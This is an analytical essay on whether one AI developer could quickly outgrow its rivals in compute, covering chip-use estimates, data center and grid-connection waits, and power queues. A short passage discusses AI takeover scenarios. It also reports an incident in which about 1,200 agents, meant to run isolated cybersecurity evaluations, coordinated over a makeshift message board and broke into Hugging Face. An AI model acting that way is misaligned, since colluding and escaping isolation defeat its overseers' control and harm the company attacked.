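# How fast could one AI developer outgrow its rivals in compute? Estimating the limits set by power, data centers and chip factories

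## Why waiting times matter in a race between AI systems

Developers of advanced AI compete for compute, the capacity of AI chips that are installed, powered and available for them to use. More compute lets a developer train larger models, run more copies of its existing models and test more research ideas. Adding compute requires chips, data centers and electricity, and a new supply of any of these takes between several months and several years. Researchers disagree about whether these delays limit how quickly one developer could pull ahead of the others.

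Suppose developers A and B each have 1 million H100-equivalents in March. (One H100-equivalent is the peak processing speed of a single H100, an AI chip from Nvidia; Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) uses the unit to compare sites that run different chips.) Because of earlier orders, each will have 2 million next March and 4 million the March after. That same month, A gains an advantage, such as a model good enough to do much of its research, and immediately orders a data center for another 1 million. The data center takes two years to open, and until then both developers' compute grows only through contracts signed before A gained its advantage. When it opens, A has 5 million H100-equivalents and B has 4 million, so A has 25% more.

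Now suppose A does not wait. In June it rents 500,000 H100-equivalents from a cloud company, which gives it 1.5 million against B's 1 million. If B had been renting those same chips, B falls to 0.5 million, and A has a three-to-one lead after three months. A could also rewrite its software so that each chip does twice the useful work, which would have the effect of a two-to-one lead without adding any chips.

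### What has to arrive before a chip can work

The supply chain for compute starts in a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A packaging plant then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that AI processors need beside them. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, a single firm supplies about 86 percent of AI processors, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) share the market for high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging. A developer facing a long wait at one supplier therefore often can't switch to another.

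Builders mount the chips in racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack that holds 72 processors in a cabinet a little over two meters tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans and air conditioning cannot remove that much heat, so operators pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips and install large chillers outside.

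A data center also needs electricity, which reaches the building through transformers and high-voltage breakers. The power comes from the public grid, from on-site generation (power made at the data center itself) or from both. OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas, for instance, was to start on its own gas-fired power and connect to the grid as it grew. If any part of this chain is missing, everything else sits idle, including the chips.

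The largest sites are usually measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts of electric power. Epoch AI estimates that a 1 GW site draws as much electricity as around a million American homes and typically costs about $30 billion. These figures refer to facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads as well as the computers. At Epoch AI's typical ratio of 1.3 between facility power and IT power, a 1 GW facility runs about 770 megawatts of IT equipment, so comparing one company's facility power with another's IT power introduces an error of nearly a third.

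*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) allows about 131 megawatts of peak facility power for 100,000 H100s, or about 760,000 H100s per gigawatt. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of them is equivalent to more H100s. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast 1.4 million H100-equivalents for Colossus 2, a site of roughly 1 GW owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. A later Epoch AI list gives 1.1 million for July 2026.

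### Lead time, throughput and backlog

A buyer of turbines or chips cares about lead time, the time from placing an order or application to having the thing in service. Throughput is how much an industry delivers per year, however long each customer has waited. Backlog consists of the orders and paid reservations that the industry has not yet delivered. Simple arithmetic connects them:

wait = backlog ÷ throughput

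Suppose gas turbine makers have orders for 60 GW and ship 20 GW a year. A buyer who orders now waits three years, but 20 GW of turbines still reach earlier buyers each year. If the makers expand to 30 GW a year, the same backlog means a wait of two years. If they instead keep shipping 20 GW a year and receive new orders for 40 GW over the next year, the backlog grows to 80 GW and the wait to four years, even though output hasn't fallen.

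The formula assumes that makers serve customers in order, that output holds steady and that the orders are real. A rich customer may buy someone else's place in line. Buyers who fear a shortage may order twice and cancel later, which makes the wait look longer than it is. Even with no backlog, buyers must wait for a turbine to be made.

A buyer who is quoted a lead time of three years knows when a new order will arrive, but can infer very little from it about how fast the industry is growing. Suppose a company starts one data center every month and takes 24 months to build each. After the first two years, it opens one every month, with two dozen more under construction. If it cut the construction time to 12 months, there would be a burst of early openings, but the pace would then return to one a month until the company started building sites more often.

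Real AI data centers behave somewhat like this. Among the sites in Epoch AI's database, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years. Over much the same period, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for the largest site by IT power doubled every ten months. The record can double in less time than a site takes to build because developers start on the next sites well before the current ones open. On that trend, a developer that needs two years to build and wants the record on opening day has to break ground on a site about five times as large as today's record holder (24 months is 2.4 doublings). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which is also much less time than most of the buildings take to construct.

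A long lead time does restrict the response to a surprise. In the example, A's discovery in March could not affect how much either developer's own building projects delivered before the second March, because both developers had settled those amounts before the discovery. The developer with larger orders before the surprise gets larger deliveries after it, whoever made the discovery.

This is one reason developers pay so much to avoid waiting. Newkirk and colleagues compared several ways of powering an AI data center across the continental United States, counting both the cost of energy and the value of the computing an owner loses during construction. Off-grid solar panels and batteries, wired for direct current, rarely had the lowest cost per unit of electricity. When the lost computing was included, they became the cheapest option in 85 percent of locations, or 55 percent if gas plants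 arrive on a faster schedule. These results come from a model and depend on what an hour of a chip's time is worth, but they give some idea of how much delays matter compared with electricity costs.

### Two views of what the waits imply

On one view, construction times keep the leading developers fairly close together, at least over a period of months. An AI system that became much more capable might write better code within a month, but its developer could not build a new fab within a few months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives three to five years as the typical time to build a fab. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of more than five years for a grid connection in some regions, and four to seven years for new gas turbines.

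*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) states this more formally by comparing the compute that existing infrastructure can support at a given time with the compute that a capability requires. As long as the capability requires more compute than the infrastructure can support, developers may have the software for it but be unable to deploy it. Some empirical evidence supports the idea that compute decides who leads. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to growth in training compute, and concludes that a developer is unlikely to stay in front without continued access to a rapidly expanding supply.

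People on the other side can accept all of these construction times, because they deny that the leader has to build. After giving its figure for fabs, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that large AI companies can sustain their growth in the near term by capturing large fractions of the existing chip stock. It cites an estimate that a single company owns between 10 and 40 percent of the world's data center AI chips at any one time. A company with 10 percent could in principle expand its stock tenfold without anyone making another chip, though it would have to outbid, persuade or dispossess every other user.

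Developers can also get around hardware delays by improving their software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out that developers can put an improved AI system to work on its successors almost immediately, whereas better hardware typically takes years of manufacturing and construction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the strongest version of this idea, in which AI systems do all the research on AI. In this scenario, the pace of progress depends only on how good the best available systems are at that research, so any gap between the leader and the rest keeps widening, and a small lead becomes insurmountable. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, add that such rapid software progress would favor whoever already owns the most chips.

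How much waiting times matter depends largely on whether software research can speed up while compute stays fixed, since researchers need compute for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, research labor can substitute for compute, so a large number of AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips. In a second model, which accounts for the scale of state-of-the-art models, labor and compute are complements, so a lack of chips for experiments would hold the extra researchers back. The data cover only four companies over eleven years and the answer changes with the choice of model, so the results should not convince anyone either way. Chan and colleagues also call the evidence on this point mixed.

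*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* mainly finds that extra compute has so far accounted for most of the progress at the frontier. But it also reports that developers differ by up to 61 times in the compute they need to reach the same capability, so better methods could still give a developer a large advantage.

The two views are more compatible than they look. Construction times limit how much a leader can gain by building, but not how much it can rent, buy or seize, or how well it uses the chips it has. They also apply to every developer. If A takes over the chips that B was renting, A avoids the two-year wait for new construction, and B faces that wait to replace what it lost. But if B works out A's discovery by September, A's new building will open long after A has lost the advantage that led it to build.

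### Why the speed of a lead matters, and for whom

In most industries, a company that gets a year ahead makes some money and then the others catch up. The worry that AI could be different comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in his book *Superintelligence* whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of that chapter, one reader gave the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Bostrom observed that rivals in strategically important technologies tend to be a few months to a few years apart, so a leap that took only days or weeks would probably leave one project ahead of all the others, while a climb over many years would leave room for several. It is hard to argue that the leap could happen in days or weeks if it needs new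 data centers, but this remains possible if it doesn't.

The rivals today are companies and states. Chan and colleagues worry about both. They describe how a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A lead can also provoke a reaction. In a discussion started by KatjaGrace, Paul Christiano thought an economically dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than a productive firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions.

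AI systems might also become rivals, probably by working through human organizations. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested in the same discussion that an AI takeover could look like a war between human factions, with the AI as strategic adviser to one of them, rather than a war of robots against humans. AI systems have already acted well outside their instructions. Chan and colleagues recount how roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to complete cybersecurity evaluations in isolation from one another, coordinated over a makeshift message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking into a company falls far short of running its data centers. An AI system that worked through a developer would start with that developer's chips, and if it wanted more turbines, it would have to wait for them like any other buyer.

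## How to measure one developer's lead

Developers A and B each started with a known number of H100-equivalents. Real developers rarely publish theirs, so outsiders estimate the number from power capacity, spending and chip sales. They also have to decide which chips count as a developer's, and that decision can change which developer ranks first.

### Which chips to count

Ranking AI developers by the compute they own would put OpenAI and Anthropic near the bottom, below the cloud companies that supply them, because they own almost none of the chips they run on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google, the largest owner, had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world total. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute then. Anthropic spent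 $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

Most of Google's chips, however, probably do not serve Google DeepMind, its AI lab. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) works out DeepMind's part in steps:

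1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 69% were installed and running, or 3.42 million.
2. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Some of that half runs DeepMind's own Gemini models for business customers, and Epoch AI guesses 35%.
3. In the other half, DeepMind competes for chips with products such as advertising. Epoch AI guesses that it gets 57%.
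4. DeepMind's overall part is therefore 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents.

Meta has no large cloud business, but it runs recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see on Facebook and Instagram. Of its 2.31 million H100-equivalents, about 74% were running, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of those to Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI lab. Including a little rented capacity, the lab had about 1 million H100-equivalents.

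The table gives the estimates in millions of H100-equivalents. Those for the end of 2025 come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026). Epoch AI thinks each interval has a 90% chance of containing the true figure. In the ownership column, the figures for Google and Meta include chips that were not yet running.

| Developer | Chips the company or its parent owned, end of 2025 | In use, end of 2024 | In use, end of 2025 | 90% interval, end of 2025 |
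|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | almost none | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 5.0 | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | almost none | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 2.3 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| xAI | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

Google owns more than twice as much compute as Meta, and the other developers own far less than either. But OpenAI uses slightly more than DeepMind, and Anthropic uses more than Meta's lab. Use is the better measure of a lead, because a developer can train a model just as well on rented chips. Ownership matters more for what happens when a lease ends.

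Some chips are still hard to assign to one developer. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and counting the chips it uses for this might raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter. OpenAI probably can't move those chips to research, and Epoch AI leaves them out. Epoch AI does count the equivalent chips for Anthropic, because Anthropic pays for them.

A developer's lead also depends on how it uses its compute. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least 66% went to training, research and internal use. OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025. If Anthropic had divided the chips it had at the end of 2025 in the same proportions as its spending over the next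 six months, it would have had about 0.79 million H100-equivalents for research, against OpenAI's 0.87 million. OpenAI's lead would then have been 11% in research compute, compared with 46% in total compute.

Research compute covers more than a single training run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that final runs took a small part of research spending at OpenAI and at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other development work.

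Research compute is the natural measure when the question is how fast a developer can improve its models. I would still start from total compute if a surprise might decide the race, because a developer with a sudden advantage could move chips from serving customers to research, though it would lose revenue.

### Where the estimates come from

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) gives the organization's first estimates of this kind, which it calls more tentative than its usual work. Epoch based its estimate of the world total on sales. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but a chip can spend weeks or months in transit, assembly and installation before it runs. If the delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, or about 16 million. If it is two quarters, the total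 is 12 million. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025, and of weeks by the end of that year.

OpenAI is the easiest developer to estimate because it has published its power capacity. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, gave 0.2 GW for 2023, 0.6 GW for 2024 and about 1.9 GW for 2025. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute in those years at 0.1 million, 0.4 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, assuming that OpenAI added roughly the mix of chips Nvidia was selling each year. Compute roughly quadrupled each year while power tripled, because newer chips do more work per watt.

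Epoch AI assumes these gigawatts are IT power. If OpenAI meant facility power, its compute would be up to 30% smaller than the estimate. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, which is close to the power-based estimate.

The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, but as a rival it has some reason to choose a low number. Anthropic's cloud spending for the year was about 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests an even lower figure, although Anthropic uses cheaper chips and may have added many of them late in the year. But Anthropic got about 470,000 H100-equivalents from a single Amazon campus in Indiana. In May, Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total at 1 million H100-equivalents or more. It estimated xAI's at 0.6 to 0.7 million, mostly from what xAI had disclosed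 about its two large sites in Memphis.

These three developers together had 20 to 30% of the world's operating compute. Epoch AI added roughly 15% for the labs at Google and Meta and concluded that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. The September medians add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. A longer installation delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta, so the share in that case would be somewhat less than 51%.

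Which developer ranked first is much less certain than the medians suggest. DeepMind's interval contains all of OpenAI's, so either could have been ahead. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is more certain, since OpenAI had also raised about 50% more money by then.

### Shares, ratios and growth

OpenAI had 1.74 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents, a share of about 11%. That was 1.1 times as much compute as DeepMind had and 1.5 times as much as Anthropic had. These ratios measure a developer's lead, while its share shows how much room it has left to expand without new chips. If OpenAI and Anthropic both doubled their shares, the ratio between them would still be 1.5.

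A ratio changes only when growth rates differ:

ratio after t years = starting ratio × (growth factor of A ÷ growth factor of B)ᵗ

Suppose A and B start with equal compute, and A's grows fourfold each year while B's grows threefold. A is 33% ahead after one year and 78% ahead after two. A tenfold lead takes about eight years. By then A would have 65,536 times the compute it started with, so at least one of the growth rates would almost certainly have changed long before. If B only doubled each year, A would reach a tenfold lead in a little over three years, and if B stopped growing, in about 20 months.

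OpenAI's lead over Anthropic shrank in 2025. OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 4.5 and Anthropic's by about 5.7, so the ratio between them fell from 1.8 to 1.5. Another year at the same rates would bring it to about 1.2. The estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024 is rough, with an interval from 145,000 to 298,000. But some outside forecasters also expect the two companies to be close, with 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026.

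### When headroom runs out

The same formula works for a developer's share of world compute, with the world total in place of B. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and grow fourfold a year, while the world total grows threefold a year. Their combined share doubles in about 2.5 years and passes 80% within five.

The two companies can do this only because they start with so much headroom, the compute that exists but they don't yet use. Everyone else's compute still grows by a factor of 2.75 in the first year of the illustration, but by only 28% in the fifth. In the sixth year, the two companies would need more chips than the world has. If all five developers grew fourfold a year from a combined share of 38%, they would run out of headroom in a little over three years.

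Headroom is an upper limit, and approaching it is expensive because cloud customers have already reserved much of this capacity under long contracts. A developer may have to buy them out.

Once the headroom is gone, the leading developers' combined compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending on AI chips and data centers to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. Progress could continue without that, since even flat spending would keep adding chips for years.

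A chip shortage could widen or narrow a developer's lead. It protects the weaker developer only if that developer can keep its share of the supply. Suppose A and B each use half of the world's compute, and the total triples in a year. If they divide the new chips evenly, they remain equal. If A instead grows fourfold, B can only double, and A ends the year with a two-to-one lead. If chips were not scarce, B could have tripled its compute, and A's lead would have been 33%.

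### Common errors

The most recent comparable estimates describe December 2025. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, its December figure is too low by a factor of 2.8 by the following September. Epoch AI puts xAI at around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, even after xAI leased its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic. Anthropic's figure was 1.19 million in December, but Anthropic kept adding compute after that, so the two figures don't show a near tie. An up-to-date comparison is difficult because *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) listed OpenAI's suppliers in August without a new power total, and Anthropic's stock market filing gives no figure in gigawatts.

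Announced capacity far exceeds working capacity. In August 2026, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), which is more than five times the total power it used at the end of 2025. OpenAI later agreed to rent 457 megawatts from the cloud company TensorWave, with first access in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028 (ServerNews, *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*). Shortly before that agreement, TensorWave's plan to lease up to 650 megawatts at a Texas campus collapsed because the parties missed the deadline to close the deal, so an August estimate that included those megawatts would have needed correcting by November.

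Headline chip counts for xAI include chips that are not yet running and chips that xAI does not use itself. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* gives a total of 1.44 million chips by the end of 2026. When Musk gave the figures, 660,000 of those chips were not yet running and 230,000 were at Colossus 1, which left at most 550,000 for xAI itself. These figures also count physical chips, most of which are much more powerful than an H100.

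Gigawatts are a poor way to compare developers whose chips differ in age. On Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of IT power runs about 690,000 H100s, though Newkirk and colleagues allow less power per chip. The same gigawatt runs enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to equal 1.21 million H100s, or enough of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to equal about 750,000. One developer could therefore have 75% more compute than another with equal power. It also matters whether the power figure covers the whole data center or only the chips, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips alone.

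Converting everything to H100-equivalents removes most of this error, but the unit measures only peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic. Chips also differ in memory and in how quickly they exchange data, so two fleets with the same total may train the same model at different speeds.

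## How to estimate the wait for a grid connection

Most large data centers take at least some of their power from the public grid, and a developer that wants a new connection must join a queue. At the ratios given earlier, a site with 500 megawatts of facility power would run about 385 megawatts of IT equipment. That is enough to power Nvidia GB200 chips equivalent to 465,000 H100s, or about a quarter of the compute OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Grid operators class such a site as a large load, a category that starts at 20 megawatts in the federal rulemaking and 75 megawatts in Texas.

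### From application to energization

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state, and its procedure shows where the time goes. The developer applies through the utility that owns the local lines. It has to prove that it controls the site, for example with a deed or a lease, and supply a computer model of how the data center will behave on the grid. ERCOT (2026) told state regulators in August that it had reviewed 290 of these models and found only about 18% acceptable the first time. A developer whose model is rejected has 24 days to correct it or drop out of the study.

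Engineers next work out whether the existing lines and substations can carry another 500 megawatts, and what the utility would have to add if they can't. ERCOT used to study one project at a time, but each new project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which ERCOT then had to repeat (ERCOT, 2026). ERCOT had written its rules for 40 to 50 large loads at a time and received 225 requests in one year, according to the law firm Lloyd Gosselink's *ERCOT Develops New Batch Study Process for Large Load Interconnections*. It now studies projects in groups, starting with one it calls Batch Zero. A project in the group may get all the requested power, get part of it, or have to wait for a later batch.

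The developer then has to post financial security and accept its part of the cost of grid upgrades. In the central United States, the grid operator Southwest Power Pool (SPP) has proposed a limit on how much of that cost its other customers would share. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) gives the limit as $500,000 per megawatt or $25 million, whichever is less, so for a 500-megawatt site it would be $25 million. If the site needed $150 million of upgrades, the developer would owe the other $125 million, over as long as 40 years. The data center would cost about $15 billion at Epoch AI's typical price, so the developer's share of the upgrades would add less than 1%, and the time the upgrades take usually matters more than their cost.

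Once the developer has committed, the utility builds the substation and any new lines. Waiting for transformers can delay this work. Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* that completing upgrades and connecting a new site can take five to seven years or more. They also cite a veteran developer who recalled that, a few years earlier, his company could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year.

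Before the site can draw power, ERCOT checks whether the grid would stay stable with the new load. It does this four times a year, so a project that misses a deadline is delayed by about three months. Projects in the August 2026 round were expected to get power in the first quarter of 2027. The last step is ERCOT's approval to energize, or switch on, the site.

For a site that has not yet applied, the total is roughly:

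wait = time until applications open + studies and commitments + grid works + final checks

Under ERCOT's June schedule, Batch Zero developers were to submit their documents by July 10, 2026, learn their allocations in spring 2027 and see a final transmission plan that fall, so the studies and commitments would take about 15 months. Applications for the next group, Batch 1, open in summer 2027. Suppose a developer decides in December 2026 to build in Texas, applies the following July and goes through Batch 1 at the same pace. It would have a plan 22 months after its decision. If the grid needs no new construction, the final checks might take another six months, making the total wait a little over two years. If the grid needs two years of construction, ERCOT can do its checks during that time, and the wait is almost four years. With five years of construction, it is almost seven.

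These results differ almost entirely because some grid upgrades take longer than others, so the most useful thing an outsider can learn about a site is which upgrades it needs. The wait is much shorter if the site's studies are already finished, which is one reason developers buy sites that already have a connection.

### The power plants' own queue

A data center with a finished substation still needs power plants to supply it, and new plants wait in a separate queue to connect to the grid. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tracks that queue in its *Queued Up* reports. The median plant completed in 2023 had waited about five years after applying, compared with less than two years for plants completed between 2000 and 2007. At the end of 2024, the queue held roughly 2,300 GW of generation and storage. Most of it will probably never be built, since only about 13% of the capacity proposed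 in applications from 2000 to 2019 had come online by the end of 2024.

Local rules determine whether a data center has to wait for new power plants as well as for its own connection. ISO New England, the grid operator for the northeastern states, has proposed that large loads bring new power supply if they want firm service, meaning power that the operator does not plan to interrupt. The applications for the connection and the plant can proceed at the same time, so if the connection takes three years and the plant takes five, such a data center waits five years. If the rules let the data center connect without its own plant, it waits three years, but the region may run short of power.

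PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, runs the grid in 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states. It holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. Its July 2026 auction, for the year beginning in June 2028, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM needs for reliability. PJM wanted to curtail large loads that had no matching new generation, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, rejected most of that plan in October. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*).

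PJM also plans a one-time "backstop" auction to pay for new plants. FERC accepted the plan on September 29 but suspended it for five months, mainly over who should pay and how much collateral buyers should post (National Law Review, *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction*). PJM (2026) filed an amended version on October 29. If FERC approves it, bidding will run from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and PJM will publish the results on May 10. The winning plants have until the 2032/2033 delivery year to enter service, so some may start running four years after the shortage begins.

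The price is unlikely to deter an AI developer. PJM would pay winners an average of at most $555 per megawatt per day, or about $101 million a year for 500 megawatts. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data center.

### How the wait varies by place

*Large Load Reform*, a July 2026 analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives waits of up to seven years in some US regions. The International Energy Agency has estimated about seven years for a 100-megawatt data center in Northern Virginia, the world's densest cluster of data centers. A 500-megawatt site there would not necessarily wait five times as long, because both might depend on the same new transmission line.

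These figures describe the worst places, which a developer will avoid if it can choose where to build. The relevant number is then the shortest wait among the sites it could use, or the wait in Virginia if it has already bought land there.

Local politics can also change the wait faster than engineering does. DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit* reported in September that the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, had voted to pause new data center applications. Texas had attracted developers partly because it connected them quickly, but on August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center going through the connection process. ERCOT paused Batch Zero the same day and stopped approving energization for data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. Seventeen sites, with a combined planned peak demand of 6,608 megawatts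 over five years, had completed every step except that approval.

In September, Abbott added a second pause, on environmental permits, which ended in mid-November. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that one of the first permits afterwards went to SpaceX, xAI's parent company, for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase site. That was an air pollution permit, which does not connect the site to the grid. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by November 28 that ERCOT had resumed its approvals. ERCOT's audit reports are due on December 10, and state regulators meet to discuss them a week later.

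A 500-megawatt site that was ready in August would therefore have lost at least four months. It could lose much more. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in November and takes office in January, promised an immediate moratorium on data centers until lawmakers wrote stricter rules. An estimate for Texas made in December 2026 should include a considerable chance that the pause lasts well into 2027.

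The grid pause did not apply to sites below 75 megawatts. In April, ERCOT had counted 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 25 to 75 megawatts waiting to connect, averaging 56 megawatts each. A developer would need about nine sites of that average size to replace one 500-megawatt site, and they would be harder to use for a single large training run.

The pause also affects rivals unequally. Sites already running kept their power, so a developer that had opened its Texas data centers by July gained on one due to open its own in September.

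### Why queue totals mislead

In August 2026, the Texas queue for large loads held more than 474 GW, about five times the highest demand the state's grid has ever served. Most of these requests are not real, so the earlier formula of backlog divided by throughput would overstate the wait. It would give 47 years if Texas connected 10 GW a year.

Developers have good reasons to apply for more connections than they need. A data center can work almost anywhere with power and a fast internet connection, and developers don't know which utility will be quickest. Powell and colleagues describe developers who apply in several areas to find out where they can build soonest. The extra applications cost little unless the utility demands a deposit that it can keep. If a developer wants one 500-megawatt site and applies to five utilities, it adds 2.5 GW to the national total of requested capacity. Powell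 and colleagues cite analysts who think there could be ten requests for every data center that is eventually built.

ERCOT's sorting of projects gives a better idea of the real demand in Texas. In September, it conditionally placed 204 projects, with 66.4 GW, in a category for projects whose earlier studies largely secure their allocation. Another 158 projects, with 127.9 GW, still needed the group study to determine their allocation, and ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302.2 GW. The first category holds only 13% of the capacity ERCOT sorted. The three groups add up to more than the 474 GW in the August queue, so they are not a breakdown of it.

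Even fewer sites are near the end of the process. Besides the 17 that needed only approval, ERCOT expected six large loads totaling 1,959 MW in its August stability study and up to 17 totaling 6,874 MW in its November study. These would have received power in the first and second quarters of 2027. Together, the three groups add up to about 15 GW, or 3% of the queue, that might have started to connect by mid-2027. The sites would probably draw less than that by then, because at least some would take years to reach their peak demand.

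National figures shrink in the same way. The research firm Wood Mackenzie counted 1,066 GW of large-load requests to US utilities and expected the utilities to commit to about 28%, or roughly 300 GW. Exelon, which owns utilities in several eastern and Midwestern states, considered 18 GW of load likely, but the figure fell to 11 GW when it asked for financial commitments.

A signed customer does not make a project certain either. Microsoft withdrew from the data center that the cloud company Nscale was planning at Loughton, northeast of London, so a forecast that had counted the site as firm because of its tenant would have been wrong. In its audit, ERCOT asks many developers to confirm that they have an end customer, but that customer may later change its plans.

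Utilities also differ in how they turn requests into forecasts. Powell and colleagues report a survey of 24 utilities in which ten counted the full capacity that data centers had requested, eight counted a reduced amount and six left the requests out. Two utilities with identical queues could therefore publish very different forecasts.

A small percentage error in these forecasts can become a large one when an analyst subtracts existing capacity from forecast need to estimate a shortfall. Suppose a region expects to need 150 GW of capacity and has 143 GW, a shortfall of 7 GW. If its utilities lower their forecasts by 4%, the shortfall drops to 1 GW. Something similar may be happening at PJM. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that analysts at the bank Jefferies estimated the backstop auction could shrink from 6.8 GW to as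 little as 0.63 GW, because utilities had lowered their large-load forecasts. Under its amended plan, PJM would set the final target on April 28, a month after bidding closes.

The total is still useful for judging how crowded the studies will be, because engineers have to process even a speculative request until the developer withdraws it. Counting only projects whose developers have posted money and know which upgrades they need gives a better estimate of how much compute will arrive.

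### What shortens the wait

Utilities build grids for the few hours a year when demand is highest. A data center that can cut its demand in those hours may be able to connect before the utility finishes new lines or plants. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated how much load US grids could add this way. They used several years of hourly demand data for 22 grid regions that cover about 95% of US peak demand. For each region, they calculated how large a constant new load could be if it cut back enough to keep total demand within the region's existing seasonal peaks.

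The answer was 76 GW if the new loads gave up 0.25% of their annual electricity use, 98 GW if they gave up 0.5% and 126 GW if they gave up 1%. Giving up 0.5% is equivalent to shutting down completely for about 44 hours a year, but most cuts would be partial and last a couple of hours.

These figures are a reason to think that the grid has more room than the queues suggest, but they do not predict how much will connect. The calculation compares supply and demand across whole regions and leaves out the limits of individual power lines. If the only line to a site is full, spare plants elsewhere in the region do not help. The method also uses past peaks to estimate what the system can supply, although old plants retire and others fail during heat waves. According to the study, the country will still need new plants and lines.

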